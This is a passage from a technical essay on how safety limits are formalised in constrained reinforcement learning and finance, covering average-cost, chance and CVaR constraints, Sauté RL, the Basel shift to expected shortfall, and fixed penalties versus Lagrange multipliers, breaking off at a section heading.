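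Limits on average cost are tractable because the agent may randomize between episodes. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that even a single limit on average cost makes the problem NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic. If the policy may randomize, problems with limits on average cost can be solved in polynomial time, but the other kinds of limit remain hard.

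McMahan and Zhu showed that with two or more anytime limits, finding any policy that satisfies them is NP-hard, let alone finding a good one. A small change in a limit can also greatly change the best achievable value. For example, if a bag can hold 10 kilograms and the only valuable item weighs exactly that much, cutting the capacity to 9.99 kilograms reduces the best achievable value to zero. Linear programming and other methods that rely on gradual change therefore don't work here.

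These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and the problem becomes much easier if the agent may slightly exceed the limit. McMahan and Zhu's exact method adds the running total of costs to the agent's state, so that the policy can depend on it. The difficulty is that the number of possible totals can double with every step. Their approximate method rounds costs down to multiples of some unit ℓ. Rounding removes less than ℓ from the cost of each step, so over H steps the agent exceeds the budget by at most Hℓ. Its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy that stays within the true budget. The method is fast as long as no single cost is enormous compared with the budget.

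In tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate method, with a permitted overspend of 10%, handled 100 steps in about two seconds. An agent that must not overspend can plan with a budget about 9% smaller, so that a 10% overspend still fits within the real one. In theory this can greatly reduce the reward, but in tests of up to 50 steps the strict and lenient versions earned similar rewards, even in the worst of ten trials.

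McMahan later extended this approach to chance constraints and to combinations of different constraints. When the number of constraints is fixed and the problem's states can be listed, the resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time and exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. It was the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints in this setting, more than a decade after researchers had introduced them.

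Intractability is therefore a good reason to loosen a strict limit slightly, but not to replace it with an average. Allowing a 10% overspend still rules out policy B, which spends 100 times its budget in one episode out of 100. This argument applies most clearly to small problems. In large problems with neural network policies, neither the linear program nor McMahan and Zhu's method applies directly, and the choice of definition depends on which one works well with gradient descent.

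### Tracking the remaining budget

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) applied almost-sure limits, which hold with probability one, to large problems. They did so because limiting the average cost isn't enough for some tasks. A plane that lands safely with probability 0.99 may not be safe enough, and a car that keeps to its lane on average can cause a catastrophe.

Sauté RL gives the agent an extra number $z_t$, the budget it has left. This starts at the full budget d and changes after each step according to

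$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d .$$

The agent observes its remaining budget as part of its state, so it can take risks when the budget is large and become careful when little is left. Sootla and colleagues also change the objective. The agent incurs the ordinary cost of the task, such as time or energy, while the remaining budget is at least zero, and an infinite cost once it falls below zero. Any policy with a finite average cost must then stay within the budget with probability one.

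The method changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works as a wrapper around standard algorithms. Unlike many methods from control theory, it doesn't require a partial model of the environment or a policy already known to be safe. Because the budget is part of the state, one trained policy can work for several budgets.

But computers can't train on infinite costs, so the agent instead receives a large finite penalty n at each step after it exceeds its budget. Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. For any fixed n, however, the agent again minimizes an average, and it may accept a small chance of exceeding its budget. If a shortcut saves 1 unit of task cost but carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of 1,000 units in penalties, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the agent takes the shortcut.

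Discounting also loosens the limit. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, an agent can do harm with a cost of 1 at every step forever and stay within the budget, because the budget left after each step is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10.

Sauté RL offers a partial test of whether convenience keeps people using averages. By 2024 two of the shared libraries included it, so trying an almost-sure limit had become fairly easy, but average limits are still common. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* counts a policy as feasible if its expected total cost is within the threshold. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning (2026)* reviews CPO (constrained policy optimization), Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, another well-known algorithm, and notes that they all constrain an expectation. This suggests that convenience isn't the whole explanation, although a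 few papers can't show how the whole field has responded. Engineers may also prefer averages because stricter limits reduce reward, or because they want to compare their results with earlier ones. Sauté RL may also still be less convenient, since its penalty n is another number to tune.

### When the average limit is stricter

So far the average limit has looked like the lax option, but that depends on what the cost counts. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is a small probability δ, the average limit is stricter than a chance constraint, as in the earlier example of humanoid and aerial robots. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

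$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{t} P(\text{unsafe at step } t) .$$

This inequality is called the union bound.

The exact relation is $\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$, where the last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have any. If violations last a single step, limiting the average is almost the same as limiting the probability of any violation. For example, if each of 100 steps is independently unsafe with probability 0.0001, the average number of unsafe steps is 0.01 and the probability of at least one is 0.00995. But if a robot that falls over stays down for 200 steps, a limit on the average is 200 times as strict as the same limit on the probability.

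Ease of optimization also led some researchers to adopt a stricter definition of safety than the one they had started with. Wachi and colleagues call joint chance constraints very hard to solve directly, and say that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions.

The union bound is strict enough that it can rule out good policies, especially over long episodes. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, avoid the bound by adding a variable to the state that is 1 if the episode has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is then the average final value of that variable, which dynamic programming can handle by working backward from the last step. The best policy is a random choice, made once at the start, between two deterministic policies.

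The same variable lets a limit on average cost express the chance constraint exactly. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for its first unsafe step and 0 for later ones, its average cost equals the probability of an unsafe episode. This works only if the state holds enough information to compute the cost. One yes-or-no variable is enough for unsafe states, but a limit on accumulated harm requires the agent to track the running total, which brings back the difficulty of the knapsack problem.

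Schmid and colleagues warn that the policies their method finds can be "controversial". When every safe action scores poorly on the task objective, the best policy may choose actions that are likely to violate safety. Once an episode has become unsafe, it counts as a failure whatever happens next, so the chance constraint gives the agent no further reason for caution. A limit on the average number of unsafe steps still penalizes each additional one, which is useful for a robot that has knocked someone over and might do so again.

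### What discounting does to the guarantee

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 work on humanoid and aerial robots, shows how this stricter average limit performs in practice. The researchers wanted to keep the probability of an unsafe episode below δ, and their theory allows them to optimize that probability directly. They found that doing so "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse, with only one yes or no per episode. They therefore limited the average number of unsafe steps instead. This is unusually clear evidence that they chose the limit because it was easier to optimize.

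They also discounted later costs, because training worked better that way. This weakens the guarantee. An unsafe step at time t now counts as only $\gamma^t$, so many late violations can fit into a small budget. The researchers proved that meeting the discounted limit guarantees only that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most

$$\delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k},$$

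where T + 1 is the number of steps. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the original guarantee holds. They used γ = 0.99, with ten-second episodes of 500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 steps for the drone. For the humanoid, κ is about 30 and δ is 0.1, so the bound on the probability is 3. For the drone, κ is about 2,300 and δ is 0.05, so the bound is about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, these bounds guarantee nothing.

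The problem is not just a loose proof. In the humanoid's case, an unsafe step at the end of an episode counts for about 0.0066 of one at the start, while the total discounted budget is about 0.02. A policy that was unsafe in the last two steps of every episode would meet the limit, even though the target was to be unsafe in at most 10% of episodes. The drone could spend the last 76 steps of every episode, about three quarters of a second, in an unsafe state. (These figures use the plain count of unsafe steps. In training, the researchers used a smoothed version that is slightly stricter, and they averaged discounted costs from many starting points within episodes, which gives late violations more weight.)

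The paper's correction is to divide the permitted rate of unsafe steps by κ, which restores the guarantee but makes the limit about 30 times as tight for the humanoid and 2,300 times as tight for the drone.

In the experiments, the discounted limit worked much better than its guarantee would suggest. The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. The humanoid had to keep its body above 0.4 meters while squatting, for example, and its body and head below 0.2 meters while crawling. At each update, the algorithm takes the same step as a standard method called PPO, unless that step would risk breaking the safety limit. In that case, it takes the closest step that satisfies a safety condition.

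They measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation, the quantity they originally wanted to limit. In simulation, their method had far fewer unsafe episodes than plain PPO in the walking task and reached a similar final reward. In the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe behavior did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which varied from task to task. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone dodged two approaching obstacles.

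These results support using the average count as a training signal, but not treating it as proof of safety. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the theorems' assumptions, including the number of episodes required per update.

### How large the budgets are

Whether an average limit is strict or lax depends heavily on the budget. Circle2D, a small benchmark that Eckel and colleagues introduced for quick tests, charges 1 for each unsafe step and sets a limit of 5 in episodes of at most 50 steps. The budgets in the robot experiments are far smaller:

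| Task | Unsafe steps allowed per episode, on average | Steps per episode | Allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D | 5 | up to 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Drone | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

All three tasks limit the average number of unsafe steps, but the drone's limit is 2,000 times as strict as Circle2D's, based on rates that ignore discounting and assume full-length episodes. With a budget of 5, the union bound does not constrain the probability of a violation, and an agent can enter the forbidden zone in every episode and still meet the limit.

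Results from Circle2D also show how an average can hide the worse episodes. On the third of its four levels, policies trained with CPO had an average cost of 4.94 over three training runs, just within the limit of 5, but the average in the worse half of episodes was 6.35. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, two larger sets of benchmark tasks, also use average cost to measure a trained policy's safety, so they give researchers little reason to reduce the worst outcomes.

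The mathematics of average limits allows a tighter budget than Circle2D's. If a benchmark designer set the budget at 0.05, an agent that met it would have an unsafe step in at most one episode out of 20, but it would have to learn from much rarer events. The drone trained for about 790 million simulated steps, compared with one million for the agents in Circle2D, although its task was also much harder.

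## Conditional value at risk instead of the worst case

The average over the worse half of episodes, which exposed the problem in Circle2D, is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR lies between the average of all outcomes and the single worst one. It can be applied to financial losses, power cuts, collisions or the harm done by a language model's answers. In finance, CVaR has often replaced value at risk (VaR), which is harder to optimize and less strict.

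### Three measures of the same losses

Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely outcomes. Ranked from smallest to largest, the 95th loss is 9 and the last five are 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43. The 95% VaR is the smallest value that at least 95% of the losses do not exceed, which is 9. The 95% CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of losses, (10 + 12 + 15 + 20 + 43)/5 = 20. The maximum loss is 43.

| Limit | VaR (9) | CVaR (20) | Maximum (43) |
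|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | fails | fails | fails |
| 10 | passes | fails | fails |
| 25 | passes | passes | fails |
| 50 | passes | passes | passes |

A limit on VaR is a chance constraint, so it doesn't account for how large the worst losses are. If the largest loss were 4,300 instead of 43, VaR would still be 9, but CVaR would rise to about 871.

The chosen fraction determines how close CVaR is to the worst case. For the original losses, the average of the worst 3% is 26, and the average of the worst 1% is the maximum, 43. But for any fixed fraction, a CVaR limit gives little protection against very rare disasters. If losses are never negative, a limit of 20 on the 95% CVaR allows a 1% chance of losing 100, or a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million.

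### A formula that avoids finding the tail first

To compute CVaR from its definition, an analyst first has to find the worst 5% of outcomes, and these change with the portfolio, as the periods that counted toward semivariance did. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this step. For a loss L and a level β, such as 95%, they proved that

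$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \min_t\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The expectation is the average excess over t, where losses below t count as zero excess, and 1 − β is the tail fraction. In the example, with t = 9, the five largest losses exceed t by 1, 3, 6, 11 and 34. These sum to 55, so the average over all 100 outcomes is 0.55. Dividing by the tail fraction, 0.05, gives 11, and adding t gives the CVaR, 20. With t = 12 the result is 20.4, and with t = 8 it is at least 20.2.

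The minimum falls at the VaR because raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount but reduces the excess of every loss above t. While more than 5% of losses are above t, the reduction, after division by 0.05, is larger than the increase, so the total falls. When fewer than 5% are above t, the total rises. In this example, exactly 5% of losses are above t for every t from 9 up to 10, so the result stays at 20 over that range. The lower end of the range is the VaR, so the calculation gives both the VaR and the conditional value at risk.

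An optimizer can therefore choose t and the portfolio at the same time. A portfolio's loss is linear in the fraction of money in each asset, so the excess over t is convex in those fractions and t together. Its average over the outcomes is also convex.

If the analyst represents the future by $N$ scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program. Each scenario $k$ gets an extra variable $u_k$, which must be at least zero and at least $L_k - t$. The program minimizes $t + \frac{1}{N(1-\beta)}\sum_k u_k$. Ordinary software can solve this for thousands of scenarios.

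VaR has no comparable formula. To minimize the 95% VaR over 100 scenarios, the optimizer has to choose five scenarios to ignore and make the largest remaining loss as small as possible. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five. Solvers represent the choice with one yes-or-no variable per scenario, and the problem gets much harder as the number of scenarios grows.

Like the requirement on the robot with the fire extinguisher, a VaR limit can forbid a mixture of two acceptable choices. Suppose an investor can lend to two borrowers, each with an independent 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. If the investor lends all the money to one borrower, the 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If the investor splits the money equally, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so the VaR is half the money. The CVaR instead falls with diversification, from 80% of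 the money with one borrower to about 52% with two.

Some researchers say they use CVaR because it is easier to optimize. Mausser and Romanko (2014), in *CVaR Proxies for Minimizing Scenario-Based Value-at-Risk*, write that this "computational advantage motivates using CVaR as a substitute", and set aside the question of which measure is better. Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted a practical method, but they also thought CVaR was the better measure for managing risk, partly because VaR can penalize diversification.

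Even an investor who wants a low VaR may do better by minimizing CVaR. Mausser and Romanko tested this on two sets of 100 stocks, one with nearly normal returns and one with far more extreme returns. They chose portfolios using up to 20,000 scenarios and measured each portfolio's VaR on a million others. For the nearly normal stocks, minimizing CVaR at the best of 500 levels always gave a lower VaR on the new scenarios than minimizing VaR directly for 30 minutes. Minimizing CVaR at the same level as the target VaR also did better, unless the tail contained very few scenarios. When minimizing VaR directly with few scenarios, the solver could find a portfolio with a very low VaR, but that portfolio did worse on new data. With many scenarios, the solver often ran out of time. The comparison slightly favors CVaR at its best level, because Mausser and Romanko picked that level using the test scenarios.

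### How much stricter CVaR is than a chance constraint

Nemirovski and Shapiro showed that the CVaR limit is the tightest of a broad class of convex conservative approximations of a chance constraint. A chance constraint counts violations with a step function, which is 1 when z, the loss minus its limit, is positive and 0 otherwise. They replaced the step with a convex function that is never negative, never decreases and equals 1 at z = 0. Such a function never falls below zero or its tangent line, so if its slope at z = 0 is a, it is at least max(0, 1 + az) everywhere. This lower bound has the same shape as the hinge loss from the opening section. With the best choice of a, requiring the average of max(0, 1 + az) to be at most 5% is the same as limiting the 95% CVaR.

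The extra strictness depends on how quickly large losses become rare. The table compares a normal distribution with a power law in which a loss twice as large is eight times as rare. The figures for the normal distribution are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Level | Normal: VaR | Normal: CVaR | Normal: CVaR/VaR | Power law: CVaR/VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
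| 99% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 3.96 | 1.06 | 1.5 |

Deo and Murthy (2025) proved in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* that the cost of the best decisions follows the same pattern. One of their examples is an electricity distributor that must install enough capacity to avoid serious shortages with very high probability. As the permitted probability of a shortage shrinks toward zero, the relative extra cost of using CVaR disappears if extreme demand is very rare, as in a normal distribution. With heavier tails, such as a power law, the CVaR solution can cost more by a constant factor, which is larger for heavier tails. But in the limit that solution is a scaled-up version of the best one, so the distributor can remove most of the extra cost by scaling down all the capacities together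 until the probability of a shortage rises to the permitted level.

At less extreme levels, the waste can be considerable. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, who work on engineering problems such as power flow and disease control, describe the CVaR approximation as "often quite conservative in practice" in *Event Constrained Programming* (2025). Other researchers have replaced the step function with an S-shaped curve that follows it more closely, which brings the requirement closer to the chance constraint engineers wanted. But that curve isn't convex, so an optimizer may settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

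### Estimates from samples can lose the guarantee

The CVaR formula contains an expectation, which can be hard to compute even when the problem is convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro knew of no efficient way to compute it in general, even when the loss is a weighted sum of independent random quantities with simple distributions. So they replaced max(0, 1 + z) with the exponential function. The average exponential of such a sum is a product of one factor per quantity, so it is easy to compute when the individual factors are. But the exponential is higher than max(0, 1 + z) everywhere except at z = 0, so the resulting requirement is even stricter than the CVaR requirement.

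The usual alternative is to estimate CVaR from samples. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, warn that limiting the estimate may no longer guarantee the chance constraint, and that nobody knows exactly how many samples would be enough. Suppose a robot's cost may exceed 10 in at most one run in 1,000, and its policy has a cost of 50 in one run out of 500 and zero otherwise. The policy breaks the chance constraint, and its true 99.9% CVaR is 50. But if a test contains no bad runs, the estimated CVaR is zero, and the chance of that is 67% with 200 runs and 14% with 1,000.

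Optimization makes this worse, because it favors policies that happen to look safe on the sample. Deo and Murthy estimated a chance constraint directly from 1,000 samples in a transportation problem. When the target was stricter than a 1% chance of violation, the resulting solutions violated the constraint much more often than the target allowed. None had a true violation probability below one in 1,000, however strict the target. To do better, they had to assume that the tail follows a regular pattern and extrapolate from more frequent violations. The CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint only if the distribution used to compute it is accurate enough in the tail.

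### Why investors and engineers rarely limit the worst case

A CVaR limit is weaker than the same limit on the maximum loss, but ease of optimization doesn't explain why investors prefer CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that minimizing a portfolio's largest loss over a set of scenarios is also a linear program. This program is smaller than the one for CVaR because it needs only one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the loss in every scenario.

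A better explanation is that a finite worst case may not exist. If returns are normally distributed, any loss is possible, so no risky portfolio satisfies a limit on the maximum loss. A sample always has a largest loss, but that loss tends to grow with the sample size. The largest of 100 normally distributed losses averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million averages about 4.9. The 95% CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean regardless of sample size, apart from sampling error. CVaR can also be infinite, as it is for a power law in which doubling the size of a loss only halves its frequency.

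Even where a worst case exists, protecting against it can cost too much. Ovalle and colleagues give the example of a power grid that must stay within its operating limits in every extreme weather event, including a category 5 hurricane. Protection is especially expensive when the worst case requires many independent things to go wrong at once. Suppose a design must absorb the sum of 100 independent errors, each between −1 and 1 with an average of zero. It needs a margin of 100 to be safe in every case, but by one of the bounds that Geng and Xie review, a margin of 31 is enough to keep the chance of failure below 1%.

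Computation can still affect the choice of definition when a design must withstand every disturbance in a continuous range. Geng and Xie report that such problems are tractable for linear constraints and the usual kinds of range, but NP-hard for some nonlinear constraints. In those cases, being hard to optimize is another reason not to define safety by the worst case.

### The change in bank capital rules

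Banks that trade securities must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, began to let banks calculate the amount with their own models, using VaR. The Committee later replaced VaR with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall. It proposed the change in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) and settled on a level of 97.5% in a second consultation paper with the same title (2013). It published the final standards in January 2016.

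The timing is only weak evidence that the safety definition changed for convenience. The better algorithm appeared in 1999, but the proposal came 13 years later, after a financial crisis. The Committee said it proposed the change because VaR misses tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. It also found that VaR had encouraged banks to take such risks. For example, a trader could insure others against a disaster with a probability of 0.9% and collect the premiums, while the 99% VaR showed no loss.

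Regulators also need an easily optimized measure less than investors do, because they only have to calculate the risk of portfolios that banks already hold. The Basel change is therefore poor evidence that people adopt CVaR because it is easy to optimize. Familiarity better explains the earlier use of VaR, which the Committee attributed largely to historical precedent and industry practice, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*.

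The amount of computation required did influence another part of the 2013 proposal. Each bank had to base its expected shortfall on the most severe 12 months for its portfolio since at least 2005. Searching for that period with every risk factor (the prices and rates that affect the portfolio) would have taken a lot of computation, and many factors lacked data that far back. The Committee therefore proposed that banks search with a reduced set of factors and scale up the result. If the reduced set gives an expected shortfall of 80 today and 200 in the stressed period, and the full set gives 100 today, the bank uses 200 × 100/80 = 250. This estimate could be too high or too low, because the risk from the omitted factors may not grow in the same proportion as the risk from the others.

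The old rules used VaR at 99%. CVaR is stricter than VaR at the same level, but the new rules set it at 97.5%, which nearly canceled the extra strictness. For normally distributed losses, the 99% VaR is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% CVaR is 2.338, a difference of about 0.5%. The Committee described the new level as giving a "broadly similar level of risk capture", with more stable results. The difference is larger when extreme losses are more common. For the power law in the table above, the new measure is about 11% higher than the old one.

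Because the new measure is CVaR at 97.5% and the old one is VaR at 99%, the new one isn't always stricter. If a portfolio loses 20 with a probability of 1.2% and otherwise nothing, its 99% VaR is 20, but its 97.5% CVaR is 20 × 1.2/2.5 = 9.6. With a limit of 10, the portfolio fails under the old measure and passes under the new one. The trader's disaster insurance passes under the old measure and fails under the new one if the possible loss is large enough.

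The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with the losses that actually follow. *In-depth introduction*, an explainer on expected shortfall from the trade publication Risk.net, notes that this "looks odd to some". The main reason for using expected shortfall is that it accounts for the size of losses beyond VaR, but a VaR backtest only counts the days when losses exceed VaR. In the example of 100 losses, changing the largest from 43 to 4,300 would leave the count the same. But the count is easy to check, because a correct 99% VaR model should have two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A direct test of the 97.5% expected shortfall would have to judge the average size of the losses on about six days a year. Ease of checking is a plausible reason to keep VaR in the rules after expected shortfall replaced it as the measure of risk.

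Few banks may end up using their own expected shortfall models to set capital. Regulators were supposed to apply the standards by January 2019, according to the BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. In 2026, the rules were still incomplete in several places:

- The American proposal had no implementation deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.
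- In April, Britain was still reviewing the American and European proposals before finalizing its rules for internal models, according to Devasabai (2026), in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*.
- The European Union was still preparing its final reforms in December, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

Banks can instead use a standardized approach, in which regulators supply the formulas and risk weights. Two banks already under the new rules, BMO and UBS, chose this option, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). Temporary relief granted in June did little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*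 (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expected further reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly. Expected shortfall still affects the standardized approach indirectly, because the Committee planned to use it to set the risk weights.

### CVaR when decisions come in sequence

CVaR is much less convenient in reinforcement learning than in choosing a portfolio, because the CVaR of a total cost doesn't follow the step-by-step rule that makes the average cost easy to compute.

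*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the difficulty. An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it can play safe and receive 0, or gamble, with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. Since outcomes here are measured as gains, CVaR is now the average of the lowest outcomes, and higher is better. The agent's objective is to maximize the average of its worst 70% of outcomes.

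| When the agent evaluates its options | Play safe in A | Gamble in A |
|---|---|---|
| Before it knows its state | 2.9 | −7.1 |
| After it finds itself in A | 0 | 14.3 |

Before the agent knows its state, the gain of 100 has a probability of 30%, so it falls entirely outside the worst 70% of outcomes and doesn't count toward the CVaR. Once the agent is in A, the gain has a probability of 60%, and half of that falls within the worst 70%. The agent therefore plans to play safe but prefers to gamble once it is in A. Because of this time inconsistency, an algorithm can't simply apply the same CVaR at every step.

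One correct method adds the running total to the agent's state. For a fixed t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the average excess over t is then an ordinary expected cost, which standard algorithms can minimize. The designer then searches for the best t. But the running total can take a huge number of values, the same difficulty as with anytime constraints, and many researchers considered the method too inefficient.

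In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a more convenient method. It tracks a risk level between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of worst outcomes that matters from the current state onward. Because the level has a fixed range, a computer can approximate it with a grid. Many researchers adopted the method, including some who worked on motion planning for automated vehicles, and several published proofs that it finds the best policy. Hau and colleagues showed that these proofs were wrong and that the method can fail to find the best policy no matter how fine the grid is.

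Suppose the agent in the example now cares about the worst half of its outcomes. Playing safe has a CVaR of 0 and gambling has a CVaR of −14, so the best possible value is 0, but the method returns 4. The error comes from the order of moves when CVaR is treated as a game against an opponent who decides how much of the worst half comes from A and how much from B. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent chooses. If the agent plays safe, the opponent takes the whole worst half from A, for a value of 0. The method reverses the order, so the agent can respond to the opponent's choice. If the opponent takes everything from A, the agent switches to the gamble, which is worth 40 on average. The opponent therefore does best by taking 60% from A, which gives a value of 4.

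No real policy achieves 4, because a real agent can't see the opponent's choice. At the 60% split, playing safe and gambling are equally good in A, so the method could return the gamble, whose true value is −14. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when an algorithm uses it to choose one.

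A similar decomposition does work for VaR, because it maximizes over both the division of the risk level and the choice of action, and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter. VaR is harder than CVaR to optimize in a portfolio, but it is the one that allows this shortcut in sequential decisions, so which definition is more convenient depends partly on the problem.

Godbout and Durand (2025) explained the failure in more detail in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that, for policies that choose actions according to the current state and risk level, the method never understates CVaR but can overstate it, which makes a policy look safer than it is.

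They then worked out when the reported value is correct. It must be possible to assign a risk level to every point on every path the agent might take so that three conditions hold. The levels reflect how much each path contributes to the true worst outcomes, the average of the next levels at each step equals the current level, and the policy takes the path's actions at those levels. In another of Hau and colleagues' examples, the first two conditions require a risk level of 1 in a certain state, but the policy takes the relevant action there only at levels of 0.5 or below. No assignment satisfies all three conditions, so the reported value is too high. This problem can't occur if the policy's actions don't depend on the risk level.

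The method appealed to people partly because one training run seemed to produce a policy for every degree of caution. Godbout and Durand proved that this is impossible in general. In their example, agents that start with risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all need to reach the same state with a level of 0.5, but each has a different best action there. A single policy that sees only the state and the risk level can't choose the best action for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each degree of caution, which gives up much of the convenience that made the method popular.

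## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers instead of hard limits

Limits on average cost, the probability of harm and CVaR each set a number that a policy must not exceed. Engineers who train neural networks often penalize harm in the training objective instead, which they can do in three ways that are easy to confuse. Let f(x) be the quantity to minimize, such as a model's error, g(x) the safety cost, and ε the limit on that cost.

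- A fixed penalty minimizes $f(x) + c\,g(x)$, where the engineer chooses the price c before training. The limit ε doesn't appear.
- A Lagrange multiplier method uses $f(x) + \lambda\,(g(x)-\varepsilon)$ and adjusts the price λ during training, aiming to bring the cost within the limit.
- A classical penalty method minimizes $f(x) + \rho\,\max(0,\,g(x)-\varepsilon)$, or the same expression with the excess squared. It charges only for cost above the limit.

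With a fixed penalty, each training step moves x slightly down the slope of the sum. A multiplier method also updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(g(x)-\varepsilon)\big), \qquad x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\big(\nabla f(x) + \lambda\,\nabla g(x)\big).$$

Here η and α are step sizes. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.1 and the multiplier is 2. If the current cost is 35, the multiplier rises to 3. If the cost then falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 2.5. Setting η to zero gives a fixed penalty.

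Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers are both convenient. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) attribute the popularity of fixed penalties to three advantages: ordinary training software can minimize the sum of the objective and the penalties, the method works for any differentiable problem, and each step takes little more computation than usual. They criticize fixed penalties, so their account is only indirect evidence of why others use them. Multipliers need "relatively small code changes", according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

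### An example that no fixed penalty can solve

Ramirez and colleagues look for the angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest permitted angle, 30 degrees. A fixed penalty minimizes cos x + c sin x instead:

| Price c | Sum at 0° | Sum at 30° | Sum at 90° | Angle with the lowest sum |
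|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 90° |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | 90° |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0° or 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0° |

Minimizing cos x plus a weighted sin x never selects 30 degrees, whatever the weight. The minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit, until the weight exceeds 1 and the minimum moves to 0 degrees, which is safe but has the worst possible value of cos x. At a weight of 0.577, the correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem, 30 degrees has the highest sum of any angle.

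This happens because the problem isn't convex. For every penalty weight, the sum is dome-shaped, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. More generally, on a plot of every achievable pair of objective and penalized quantity, a fixed weight can select only points on the edge that a straight line can touch without cutting through the plotted region. It misses any good compromise where the edge curves inward.

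When a problem is convex, the right multiplier can enforce the limit. To minimize (x − 3)² with x at most 1, an engineer can minimize (x − 3)² + 4x, which gives exactly x = 1. But the engineer has to know that the right multiplier is 4, because a multiplier of 2 gives x = 2, which breaks the limit, and a multiplier of 5 gives x = 0.5, which is stricter than necessary.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties from their criticism, and the same example shows why. The sum cos x + 2 max(0, sin x − 0.5) is 1 at both ends of the range and reaches its minimum of 0.87 at 30 degrees. Any penalty weight above about 1.73 puts the minimum there. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite weight recovers the exact solution. Squaring the excess makes the slope smooth but allows a small violation; with a weight of 50, the minimum is at about 30.4 degrees. Even an exact penalty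 doesn't make the problem convex. With a weight of 2 on the unsquared excess, gradient descent that starts above about 63 degrees converges to 90.

### The cost of finding the price

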